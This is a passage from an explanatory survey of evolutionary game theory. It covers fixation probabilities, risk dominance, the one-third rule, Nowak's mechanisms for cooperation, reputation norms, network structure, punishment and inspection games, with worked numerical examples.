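| 1 | 1/3 | 0.0041 | 0.000034 | 99.2% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.000028 | 0.0046 | 0.6% |

All four chances are below the neutral 0.01, but their ratio determines how much time the population spends in each state. In the second row, people hunt hare almost all the time, even though each would earn 3 instead of 2 if everyone hunted stag.

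The ratio of the two fixation probabilities depends on risk dominance, which compares the strategies' payoffs at an even split. The residents' chance of taking the population back from a single survivor, divided by the newcomers' chance of taking it over, is γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{Z−1}. Each γ appears once, so the payoff difference at each possible mix counts equally. In a two-player game, this difference changes linearly with the mix, so its average equals its value at an even split. The risk-dominant strategy therefore has the higher fixation probability in a large population. Traulsen and Hauert show that this holds for any selection intensity under the Fermi rule.

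In 1993, the economists Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, reached the same criterion by studying people who usually choose a best response but occasionally make a mistake. They called a state *stochastically stable* if the population still spends time in it as mistakes become vanishingly rare. If all 100 people in a population hunt hare, and a hare is worth 1, about 34 have to hunt stag by mistake at the same time before the others want to join them. Leaving the all-stag state takes about 67 simultaneous mistakes. If each mistake has probability ε, the probabilities of these events are of order ε^34 and ε^67, so as ε shrinks, the population spends practically all its time hunting stag, the risk-dominant choice.

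Under imitation, one mutant can be enough to convert a population, so the population spends a positive share of its time in each of the two states, and those shares depend on the relative mutation rates. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, by contrast, Fudenberg and Imhof point out that one kind of mistake can be ten times as common as the other without changing the result in the limit. This difference fades in large populations, where imitation can also lead the population to spend nearly all its time in one state. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) gives conditions under which a single equilibrium remains as mutation becomes rare and the population grows.

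Selection favours a newcomer if its chance of taking over exceeds 1/Z. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), found that when each of two strategies is the best reply to itself, this happens if the tipping point is below one third, rather than one half. This *one-third rule* applies to large populations and weak selection.

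The rule follows from the formula for ρ. The payoff difference when j people have the new strategy affects γ_j, and γ_j appears in Z − j of the products in the denominator. Differences early in the invasion therefore count most, and the average share of newcomers under this weighting is one third. For newcomers playing A and residents playing B, the newcomer is favoured if A pays better in a population that is one third A, which is to say if

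π(A, A) + 2π(A, B) > π(B, A) + 2π(B, B)

Nowak and colleagues applied this to a single tit-for-tat player among defectors, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. In a large population, selection favours the tit-for-tat player if games last more than 3 rounds on average. With four players, the average must exceed 6.75 rounds, because helping a competitor in such a small group lowers a player's own relative standing. For a given strength of selection, tit-for-tat does best in populations of intermediate size, because in very large ones a lone newcomer has to convert too many defectors against the odds.

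The result weakens the classical idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, and Nowak and colleagues proposed a stricter test for finite populations. A strategy passes if a lone newcomer earns less than the residents and has less than a 1/Z chance of taking over. In one of their examples, two strategies are stable in the classical sense, but only the first passes the new test with up to 12 players, both pass with 13 to 52, and only the second passes with 53 or more.

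The one-third rule can fail when selection is stronger. Suppose a stag is worth 4 and a hare 1, so the tipping point is one quarter. In a population of 100, a lone stag hunter takes over with probability 0.0102 at β = 0.001, just above the neutral value of 0.01, but with probability only 0.0074 at β = 0.1, because the early losses then outweigh the later gains. Stag hunting is still risk-dominant in both cases, and the population spends most of its time hunting stag.

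### Waiting for a better state

A stationary distribution describes long-run behavior, and populations may take an extremely long time to reach it. Antal and Scheuring showed in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that in games with a tipping point, each strategy's fixation probability shrinks exponentially as the population grows. Selection disfavors a newcomer's strategy until it reaches the tipping point, and in a larger population it needs more converts to get there.

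Suppose everyone starts out hunting hare in the stag hunt with hares worth 2. At β = 0.1, a lone stag hunter's strategy takes over once in about 36,000 attempts in a population of 100, and once in about 41 million in a population of 200. If everyone reconsiders once a week and one decision in 10,000 is a random switch, the population of 100 takes about 70,000 years to switch to hunting stag, and the population of 200 takes about 39 million. Less noise makes the wait even longer. According to *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009), a group of newcomers below the tipping point never takes over in the limit of very strong selection.

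Antal and Scheuring also found that a lone A-player who takes over a population of B-players needs the same average time as a lone B-player who takes over a population of A-players, however unequal their chances of succeeding. In large populations with a tipping point, these takeovers are faster than a neutral one, which takes an average of Z(Z − 1) steps in the Moran process, or about 99 replacements per person when Z = 100. Such a population stays the same for a long time and then changes quickly, so long stability is not evidence that its members are doing well or that another state would be unstable.

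These waiting times assume a well-mixed population. Fudenberg and Imhof also discuss a model by the economist Glenn Ellison, in which people are arranged in a ring and respond only to their two nearest neighbours. In that model, a single mutant can move the population out of the state that is not risk-dominant, but not out of the risk-dominant one.

Stable mixtures cause a different delay. In a finite snowdrift game, either shovellers or non-shovellers eventually disappear, but the expected time grows exponentially with the population. Traulsen and colleagues simulated such a game with 20 players. At β = 0.05, with payoffs added up, cooperation eventually took over in about 15% of cases. Whether a quarter or three quarters of the players cooperated at the start made little difference, because the population first settled near its stable mixture. At β = 0.1, cooperation took over in about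 2% of cases.

### How rare must mutation be?

The chain is accurate only if the population is almost always uniform. *How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) compares the chain's stationary distribution with that of the full Fermi process. In games without a stable mixture, the approximation is good if the mutation rate is well below 1/(Z ln Z), an order-of-magnitude threshold that is about 0.002 for 100 people. When payoffs have no effect, the paper bounds the error by 8Z(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(Z − 1)) times the mutation rate. For 100 people, this bound guarantees an error below 5% only if the rate is below 0.000012, or one random change in 83,000 decisions.

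Games with a stable mixture require a much lower mutation rate, because the mixture must break down before the next mutant arrives. The rate has to be below e^(−Z)/√Z, which is about 4 × 10^(−45) for a population of Z = 100. No real population meets this condition, which applies when the selection intensity β stays fixed as the population grows. If selection is so weak that β times Z stays around 1, the milder condition is sufficient for every game.

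In the donation game, the chain's estimate can be far off even without a stable mixture of strategies. With Z = 100 and β = 0.1, the chain gives an average cooperation level of 0.004%. If one decision in 10,000 is a random switch, the full process gives 0.2%, and the population is uniform about 95% of the time. If one decision in 100 is a random switch, 17% of people cooperate on average, and the population is uniform less than 1% of the time. Cooperation is higher because random switches keep producing cooperators and imitation removes them slowly at this selection intensity, not because cooperating has become more profitable.

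Exploration can also change which strategies do well. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009) studies public goods games with cooperators, defectors, people who punish defectors and people who can abstain. When mutation is rare, cooperation is possible only if taking part is voluntary. At moderate mutation rates, cooperation can reach high levels even when everyone has to take part. *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates* examines populations of 50 in which people use reputation to decide whom to help. Once more than about one decision in 500 is random, the amount of cooperation under different social norms and the ranking of those norms both change. A result from the chain about which norm sustains the most cooperation may therefore not hold for people who experiment more often than that.

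## Which mechanisms let cooperators survive without an enforcer?

In a well-mixed population, cooperators lose the donation game because their help goes to everyone equally. They can survive without punishment if enough of their help goes to other cooperators. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak describes five situations in which this happens and gives a minimum ratio of benefit to cost for each.

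| Mechanism | Why cooperators receive more help | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | The same two people meet again with probability w | b/c > 1/w | w above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | People know a stranger's reputation with probability q | b/c > 1/q | q above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | People deal only with k neighbours, so cooperators form clusters | b/c > k | fewer than 3 neighbours |
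| Group competition | Among m groups of up to n members, cooperative groups grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m | n less than 2m |
| Kinship | Relatives share a strategy, with relatedness r | b/c > 1/r | r above 1/3 (brothers, at 1/2, but not cousins, at 1/8) |

The condition for kinship is the easiest to derive. Suppose a share r of everyone's encounters is with relatives who use the same strategy, and the rest are with random members of the population. Cooperators and defectors receive the same help in the random encounters, but only cooperators receive b from relatives. Cooperators therefore gain an extra rb on average and lose c by helping, so they do better than defectors if rb > c. Biologists call this *Hamilton's rule*.

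Once the threshold for kinship, networks or groups is met, cooperators do better than defectors no matter how common each is. Meeting the threshold for repetition or reputation makes a population of cooperators stable, but a population of defectors remains stable too. The donation game then becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperators do better only if they are common enough.

### Repeated encounters

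Here w is the probability that two players go on to another round, not the selection intensity of the Moran process. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is five rounds when w = 0.8. As in the earlier ten-round example, a tit-for-tat player loses to a constant defector only in the first round. The total payoffs over a whole game are:

| You / the other player | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
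|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | −1 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 |

If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, these players average 10x − (1 − x) = 11x − 1, while defectors average 3x. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads once 8x exceeds 1, which means once its share passes 1/8. For other numbers, the tipping point is

x* = c(1 − w) / (w(b − c))

Nowak's condition, b/c > 1/w, only guarantees that this tipping point lies below 100%. When w = 0.4, a b/c of 3 exceeds the required 2.5, but tit-for-tat still needs a starting share above 75% to spread. It becomes risk-dominant only if b/c exceeds (2 − w)/w, which is 4 for this w. Under the one-third rule, selection favours a lone tit-for-tat player in a large finite population only if b/c exceeds (3 − 2w)/w, which is 5.5.

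A tiny minority of cooperators can still get started if its members meet each other often enough. With w = 0.8, a few tit-for-tat players among defectors do better than the defectors if more than one in eleven of their encounters are with each other. In each of those games they score 10 more than defectors score against each other, and in each of their other games they score 1 less.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

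Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, which had 14 and 63 entries. The programs in those tournaments made no mistakes. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, explain that if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident either restores cooperation or makes both defect. In a very long game, all four combinations of moves become equally common, even if accidents are rare. With b = 3 and c = 1, this lowers the average payoff from 2 to 1.

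*Generous tit-for-tat* breaks the chain of retaliation by sometimes cooperating after a defection. In Nowak's version, it does so with probability 1 − c/b, or 2/3 with these numbers. In a long game, a constant defector receives 3 in about two rounds out of three, an average of 2 per round, which is the same as each of two cooperators earns. If the probability were any higher, constant defectors would earn more than cooperators.

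*Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move if the other player cooperated and switches if the other player defected. Suppose one of two such players defects by accident. The victim did badly and switches to defecting, while the offender did well and defects again. Both now do badly, so they return to cooperating after a single round of mutual defection. The strategy does less well against constant defectors because it cooperates with them every other round, losing an average of 0.5 per round while they gain 1.5.

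Tit-for-tat's other weakness is the cycle described earlier, in which unconditional cooperators replace it and let defectors back in. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that a population without mistakes can go through this cycle and still spend nearly all its time playing tit-for-tat. When players make mistakes, an unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players earns almost 2 per round, while the tit-for-tat players earn only 1 from each other, so unconditional cooperators spread by selection instead of by luck. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* proves that defection then prevails almost all the time in large populations with rare mutation, if these are the only three strategies. The chance that a tit-for-tat player takes over from defectors shrinks exponentially with population size, while the chances of the other two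 steps in the cycle don't.

Win-stay, lose-shift players aren't vulnerable in this way. After accidentally defecting against an unconditional cooperator, they keep defecting, so they outperform unconditional cooperators. The table shows the long-run shares that Imhof and colleagues calculated for 10,000 players who can use any of the four strategies, with c = 1. Unconditional cooperators never exceed 0.1%.

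| Benefit b | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 2.5 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the limit of large populations, win-stay, lose-shift prevails if b/c is above 2. Tit-for-tat is almost never common, but without it the threshold rises to 3, because win-stay, lose-shift then has to displace defectors directly. The outcome also depends on which other strategies are available. Adding a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten leads the population to play that strategy 63% of the time at b = 1.5, where it otherwise defects almost all the time.

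Simulations with many more strategies show the same weakness and a possible remedy. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) lets players use any probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. Cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift into being too lenient. In a population of 100, more frequent exploration (random strategy changes) shortens the cooperative periods. But in a population of 1,000 under strong selection, players cooperate nearly all the time if between 0.5% and 5% of strategy changes are random, even in a donation game where the cost of cooperating is close to the benefit. Frequent exploration keeps many reciprocal strategies in circulation, which slows the drift toward unconditional cooperation.

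All these strategies require players to know what their partner just did. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes models in which checking this reduces a player's payoff. Tit-for-tat players check every round. "Trust-based" players check every round until they have seen enough mutual cooperation, then check only occasionally. They can outcompete tit-for-tat when each check reduces the payoff enough.

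### Reputation

Others can still reward a person for helping someone they will never meet again. In models of indirect reciprocity, a donor decides whether to help a recipient, bystanders judge the donor, and later donors take that judgement into account. Suppose cooperators recognise a defector with probability q and refuse to help when they do. A defector then receives b(1 − q) from a cooperator on average, instead of b. Nowak points out that, apart from a constant factor, the payoffs match those of the repeated game with q in place of w. At q = 0.8, the tipping point is therefore 1/8 again. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives a stricter condition, γq > c/b, for learners who weight future payoffs by a factor γ below 1.

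This calculation takes for granted that cooperators keep their good name when they refuse to help a defector. Whether they do depends on the *social norm*, the rule by which bystanders judge. Four simple norms differ only in how they treat behaviour toward people with a bad reputation:

| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
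| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under image scoring, anyone who refuses to help a defector looks like a defector too, so people who help selectively lose help later and would do better to help everyone. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later models showed image scoring can't stabilise cooperation once people make errors. Standing, a rule the economist Robert Sugden proposed, removes this problem by treating refusal to help a bad person as justified.

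Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched 4,096 combinations of a norm with a rule for whom to help. They found eight, now called the *leading eight*, that keep cooperation high and resist invasion in the donation game. Simple standing and stern judging are the norms of two of them. Under all eight, helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad, and good people can refuse to help bad ones without losing their standing. The eight differ in how they judge other behaviour toward bad people, such as helping them.

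Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, extended the search to 1,048,576 combinations and to stag hunts and snowdrift games. A cluster of 1,024 combinations stood out as cooperative and highly stable. In these, people in good standing help the good and refuse the bad, and a person is judged good exactly when they act as the rule for helping prescribes. Of the leading eight, only stern judging and *consistent standing* meet this description. Good people are judged the same way under both norms, but under consistent standing, people with a bad reputation can redeem themselves by helping anyone, good or bad. When errors are very rare, consistent standing is the only one of the eight that is stable in every type of dilemma studied.

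These searches assume that everyone agrees on who is good. Without that agreement, one error can produce a growing number of disagreements. If Alice wrongly believes Bob is bad and refuses to help him, bystanders who think well of Bob will think badly of Alice. If one of them then refuses to help Alice, that person loses the respect of everyone who still thinks well of her.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated this for 50 players with b = 5 and c = 1. Bystanders saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of what they saw. Each of the leading eight competed separately against unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The population followed consistent standing 89% of the time. It followed four of the others, including simple standing and stern judging, less than 1% of the time. It followed another,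 called *judging*, half the time, but the strategy's followers came to consider everyone bad and helped nobody. Even when consistent standing was common, the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

Stern judging had looked especially promising. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that it emerged from natural selection in a model with competition on several levels. But it is vulnerable to disagreement because, whatever Alice does to Bob, people who think he is good will judge her differently from people who think he is bad.

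Murase and Hilbe (2024) proved in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* that no norm can make cooperation evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent. If Alice wants Charlie's help in future, she should treat Bob the way Charlie would approve of, but she can't infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own. Helping Bob therefore has the same expected effect on her reputation whether she thinks him good or bad. If that effect is worth more than what she gives up by helping (c), she should help everyone, and if it is worth less, she should help no one, so discriminating between good and bad people is never her best choice.

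Their formulas show how two of the norms fail when bystanders assign the wrong reputation 2% of the time and b = 3, c = 1. Under simple standing, 87.5% of opinions are good, and someone who always helps is 84 percentage points more likely to receive help than someone who never does. This adds 2.52 to the helper's payoff, while helping subtracts only 1. Unconditional cooperators therefore do best and spread, which makes it easier for defectors to spread later. Under stern judging, half of all opinions are good. Helping gives a person a good reputation with half the bystanders and a bad one with the other half, so it doesn't raise their chance of receiving help, and defectors do best.

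Cooperation becomes easier to sustain as opinions become more alike, for example because many people watch the same events or gossip. If people gossip long enough before they act, the model approaches the case in which everyone agrees. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) proposes another remedy, which is to grade reputations more finely than "good" and "bad". Experiments support the more refined norms less than the theory does. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) reports that standing did no better than image scoring in experiments with people, because information was imperfect.

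### Networks

Unconditional cooperators, who don't remember or judge what others do, can survive if people interact only with a few fixed neighbours. Whether they do depends strongly on how strategies spread. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) compared several rules for how strategies spread, under weak selection in large populations.

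The simplest network is a ring in which everyone has two neighbours. Suppose a long row of cooperators borders a long row of defectors, and each cooperator pays 1 per neighbour to give that neighbour 3. The four people around the border earn:

| Inner cooperator | Border cooperator | Border defector | Inner defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Under *death–birth* updating, a random person dies and the neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. If the border defector dies, the border cooperator, with fitness 1, competes against the inner defector, with fitness 0. If the border cooperator dies, the inner cooperator, with fitness 4, competes against the border defector, with fitness 3. The cooperator is more likely to win in both cases, as it is whenever b/c exceeds 2.

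Under *birth–death* updating, a person is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to fitness, and their offspring replaces a random neighbour. Only the cooperator and defector at the border can now move it, and the defector always earns 2c more. Pairwise comparison, such as the Fermi rule, has the same effect under weak selection, since a person at the border compares payoffs of 1 and 3. A higher b raises both border payoffs equally, so no benefit is large enough to help cooperators.

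With *imitation* updating, a random person either keeps their current strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. The person's own payoff therefore also counts, which raises the threshold on the ring from 2 to 4. In our example, where the ratio is 3, selection favours cooperators under death–birth updating but not under imitation.

Ohtsuki and colleagues found the same pattern in networks where everyone has k neighbours. Selection favours cooperators if b/c > k under death–birth updating and if b/c > k + 2 under imitation. This is because when a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour. It gains b from that neighbour but loses ck by helping its own k neighbours. The derivation is approximate. In simulations with 100 and 500 people, b/c > k was necessary but not always sufficient, and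 the fit was worst for irregular networks with many connections.

Benjamin Allen and colleagues replaced this approximation with an exact result in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2017). It covers any fixed network, including networks with ties of different strengths, under death–birth updating and weak selection. Imagine two people taking random walks along the network, and let t_n be the average time until they meet if they start at opposite ends of an n-step random walk. The critical ratio of benefit to cost is

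t_2 / (t_3 − t_1)

If t_3 is not larger than t_1, selection can't favour cooperation, however large the benefit. When each of N people has k equally strong ties, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). For 100 people with four neighbours each, this ratio is 4.26, slightly above k. If everyone is connected to at least half the population, selection can't favour cooperation. Allen and colleagues found that cooperation does best in networks with strong ties between pairs.

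Laboratory tests have given conflicting results. Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) had more than 1,200 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma either on a square lattice or on a network in which some people had many more neighbours than others. Cooperation reached the same level on both, similar to the level in unstructured groups. David Rand and colleagues (2014) varied b/c and k systematically. Cooperation stayed high when b/c was greater than k. It declined when b/c was k or less, or when the experimenters reshuffled the players' positions.

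Rand and colleagues' threshold matches the theory, but this doesn't show that people behave as the theory assumes. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that participants responded to how many of their neighbours had cooperated, not to how much those neighbours had earned. People who ignore payoffs are not copying success, so none of the update rules above describes them. Neighbours in a static network also meet repeatedly, so some of their cooperation may be direct reciprocity. Reshuffling the network can't separate this effect from that of clustering, because it removes both repeated encounters and clusters. The experiments are therefore better evidence that stable, sparse connections can help cooperation than that they help for the reason in the model.

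### Competition between groups

Competition between groups can favour cooperators even though defectors do better inside every mixed group. The model behind Nowak's threshold has m groups of up to n people, and cooperators help only members of their own group. One person at a time reproduces, with a chance proportional to fitness, and the offspring joins the parent's group. A group that reaches its maximum size occasionally splits in two, and another group, chosen at random, then disappears. Groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often.

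Splits are rare enough for each group to become uniform in the meantime. The descendants of a lone cooperator therefore have to take over their own group first, and then this group's descendants have to replace all the others. For a small selection intensity ω, the chances of these two steps are

- (1/n)[1 − (b + c(n − 1))ω/2] within the group,
- (1/m)[1 + (b − c)(m − 1)ω/2] among the groups.

A cooperator's disadvantage within its group grows with the group's size, n, while a cooperative group's advantage over other groups grows with the number of groups, m. Selection favours a cooperator if its chance of taking over its group, multiplied by that group's chance of taking over the population, exceeds 1/(nm), the value without selection. This requires b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). When there are many groups, the threshold is close to 1 + n/m.

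Small groups help for both reasons, since dividing the same population into smaller groups also produces more of them:

| 100 people divided into | Required b/c |
|---|---|
| 20 groups of 5 | 1.28 |
| 10 groups of 10 | 2.25 |
| 5 groups of 20 | 7.67 |

Migration weakens the effect by bringing defectors into cooperative groups. If a group accepts an average of μ migrants during its lifetime, the threshold when there are many groups rises to 1 + μ + n/m. For 20 groups of 5, two migrants per lifetime would raise it from 1.25 to 3.25, which is above the b/c of 3 in a game with b = 3 and c = 1. Small groups therefore favour cooperation only if migration between them is also rare.

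### Are there really five rules?

Nowak unified the five mechanisms by reducing each to a two-player game between cooperators and defectors. The games for direct and indirect reciprocity are identical once q replaces w, so Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, count four ways of relaxing the dilemma instead of five. They also separate the two forms of reciprocity, which only reduce the temptation to exploit a cooperator, from the other three mechanisms, which also reduce the risk of being exploited.

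Kinship and group competition are also closely related. Nowak notes that the two games have the same structure if r = m/(m + n), which makes the threshold 1/r equal to 1 + n/m. Ohtsuki and colleagues similarly compare having few neighbours to being closely related. In all three cases, cooperators benefit because they interact with each other more often than they would by chance. In practice, though, promoting cooperation would mean limiting migration between groups under group competition, and limiting the number of connections per person in a network.

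A more serious limitation is that the thresholds for reciprocity compare one cooperative strategy with constant defection and leave out mistakes and other strategies. In an endlessly repeated game, w is 1, so Nowak's condition requires only that b exceed c. But Imhof and colleagues calculate that defectors dominate the population 97% of the time when b is 1.5 times c, because their model includes mistakes and unconditional cooperators. Meeting the threshold is necessary for cooperation to last, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much cooperation there will be. The thresholds for networks and groups also depend on weak selection and a particular rule for updating strategies.

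Researchers also disagree about what belongs on the list. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity*, a study of shared nursing, summarises a different classification by Laurent Lehmann and Laurent Keller. Their four categories are help that benefits the helper anyway, reciprocity, shared genes, and manipulation by enforcement or deception. Networks and groups are not separate categories. Nowak leaves punishment off his list. He accepts that it can raise cooperation, but argues that the evolutionary models of punishment available in 2006 all relied on reputation, group competition or networks to get cooperation started.

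## When does enforcement keep people compliant?

Punishment can make cooperation worthwhile even among strangers who will never meet again, but those who punish usually do so at a loss. Suppose groups of five play the public goods game with a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3. Everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 0 if nobody does. After the game, each player can pay 1 to take 1 away from another member. *Punishers* contribute and then fine every member who didn't.

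### Punishment by peers

Among four punishers, a defector saves 0.4 by not contributing but loses 4 in fines. Among four defectors, a lone punisher loses 0.4 by contributing and 4 by fining them, while each defector loses only 1 in fines. If a share x of a large population punishes and everyone else defects, punishers earn on average 8x − 4.4 more than defectors. Punishment therefore spreads if more than 55% of the population punishes at the start, and dies out if less than 55% does.

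Punishers also compete with second-order free riders, who contribute but never fine anyone. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* calls this the second-order free-rider problem, since punishing is itself a contribution that people can leave to others. If 5% of the population defects, second-order free riders earn 0.2 more than punishers. If nobody defects, the two types behave identically, and their shares drift by chance. Once fewer than 10% punish, defecting again earns more than contributing.

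Punishers could also fine second-order free-riders, but then someone has to fine those who don't fine them, and so on. When there is nobody to punish, it is also hard to tell who would refuse to do it. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) therefore suggests that a population may sustain cooperation better if a few defectors remain.

### Getting punishment started

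In 2007, Christoph Hauert and colleagues proposed that punishment could get started if people were free to stay out of the game. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) illustrates this model with the payoffs used here. People who abstain always earn 1, which is more than defectors earn from each other but less than contributors earn from each other. Abstaining therefore spreads among defectors. In a population of abstainers, the first person willing to play has no partner and also earns 1, but two contributors who meet earn 2 each, so contributing spreads.

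If these contributors don't punish, defectors soon replace them and the cycle starts again. Punishers keep defectors out until the population drifts away from punishing. In the long run, punishers are the most common type when participation is optional, but defectors prevail when everyone has to play.

Karl Sigmund and colleagues (2010) studied a shared enforcement fund. People pay into it before the game, much as taxpayers pay for a police force, and it fines those who then don't contribute. Payers bear this expense even when nobody defects, so they are always at a disadvantage against second-order free-riders, who contribute in the game but don't pay for enforcement. But second-order free-riders are easy to identify because they haven't paid into the fund, so it can fine them too.

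According to *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014), a shared fund for punishment is stable only if it fines people who don't pay into it, and it can evolve only if people may opt out of the game, unless its existence also serves as a signal. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) offered people both individual punishment and a fund. Most chose the fund when second-order free-riders, who cooperate but don't contribute to punishment, were also punished.

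People can also agree to punish only if enough others join in, an idea Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles developed in 2010. A lone punisher among four defectors then fines nobody and saves 4. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* explains that this effectively removes punishers' disadvantage, and reports field research in which people coordinated punishment to keep its cost down.

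Laboratory groups sometimes leave punishment to a few members. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found that participants tacitly relied on the strongest member to punish, even when that person lost money by it. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let people transfer their power to punish to someone else. Individual punishment failed to stop free-riding, but groups sustained cooperation when cooperators who didn't want to punish handed their power to those who did.

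Most of these solutions add another mechanism, as Nowak had objected. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) presents an exception, in which punishment evolves without an added mechanism when the punishment fund is itself a public resource.

### When defectors punish too

In these models, only cooperators punish, and they never fine anyone for contributing. In experiments, however, some defectors punish contributors, which is called *antisocial punishment*. David Rand and Martin Nowak (2011) therefore extended Hauert's optional game to let anyone punish anyone. Each player chooses whether to contribute, defect or abstain, and separately whether to fine contributors, defectors and abstainers. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies, compared with four in Hauert and colleagues' game. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional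 to the difference of payoff* summarises their finding that punishment no longer increased cooperation and that selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions.

The original set of four strategies also favoured cooperation, because two of them contribute and only one defects. Cooperation would be twice as common as defection even if payoffs had no effect.

García and Traulsen reply that the collapse of cooperation depends on what happens to people who abstain. If abstainers can neither impose nor receive fines, nine strategies remain, and the original result returns. Abstaining is how the population gets out of defection, so it matters whether others can fine abstainers. The right assumption depends on the situation. In a group hunt, someone who stayed at home couldn't have seen which hunters made no effort, so it makes sense to assume that this person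 doesn't punish them. It is less clear whether the hunters would punish someone for staying at home.

Antisocial punishers also have a second-order freeriding problem, because defectors who leave the punishing to others do better than defectors who punish. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) makes this argument for structured populations.

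Defectors could abuse shared funds in the same way, by setting up a fund that fines contributors. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, added such funds to a version of Sigmund's model with 50 players. When players couldn't see which funds existed, cooperation fell by about 6 percentage points. Hardly anyone supported an antisocial fund for long, but those who did helped defectors displace contributors.

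The outcome was very different when players could see the funds before deciding whether to contribute. The model then had 65 strategies, but the population settled into a mixture of two types. *Supporters* pay 0.7 for a fund that fines defectors, and they contribute. *Opportunists* pay nothing for the fund and contribute only if there is one. Suppose one supporter is enough to set up a fund, and contributors earn 2 when everyone contributes. Supporters always earn 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. If a share x of the population is opportunists, an opportunist in a group of five earns 2 unless all four others are opportunists too, in which case everyone earns 0. The two types therefore earn the same when

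2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3

This gives x = 77%. The remaining 23% are supporters, and 73% of groups have at least one. Second-order free-riding is still common, but it limits itself, as in the snowdrift game. When supporters become rare, opportunists are often in groups without a fund, so supporting one gives a higher payoff. If a fund needs two supporters, the supporters' share rises to 43%, and 72% of groups have a fund. The model assumes that funds work as intended, so it leaves out corruption.

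### Inspectors and violators

Officials who enforce rules are usually a separate population with their own payoffs. Suppose disinfecting gear costs an oyster grower 1, and an inspector who finds dirty gear imposes a fine of 4. Complying is cheaper when the probability of inspection times the fine exceeds the cost of disinfecting, which here means an inspection rate above 25%.

Inspectors face a similar choice. If an inspection costs an inspector 1 and finding a violation earns a reward of 5, inspecting pays when more than 20% of growers violate. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the general formulas for the balance point:

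- violation rate = cost of an inspection / inspector's reward,
- inspection rate = gain from violating / fine.

Now let growers copy successful growers and inspectors copy successful inspectors. If x is the share of growers who violate and y the share of inspectors who inspect, and both groups adapt equally fast, the replicator equations are

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 4y)

y′ = y(1 − y)(5x − 1)

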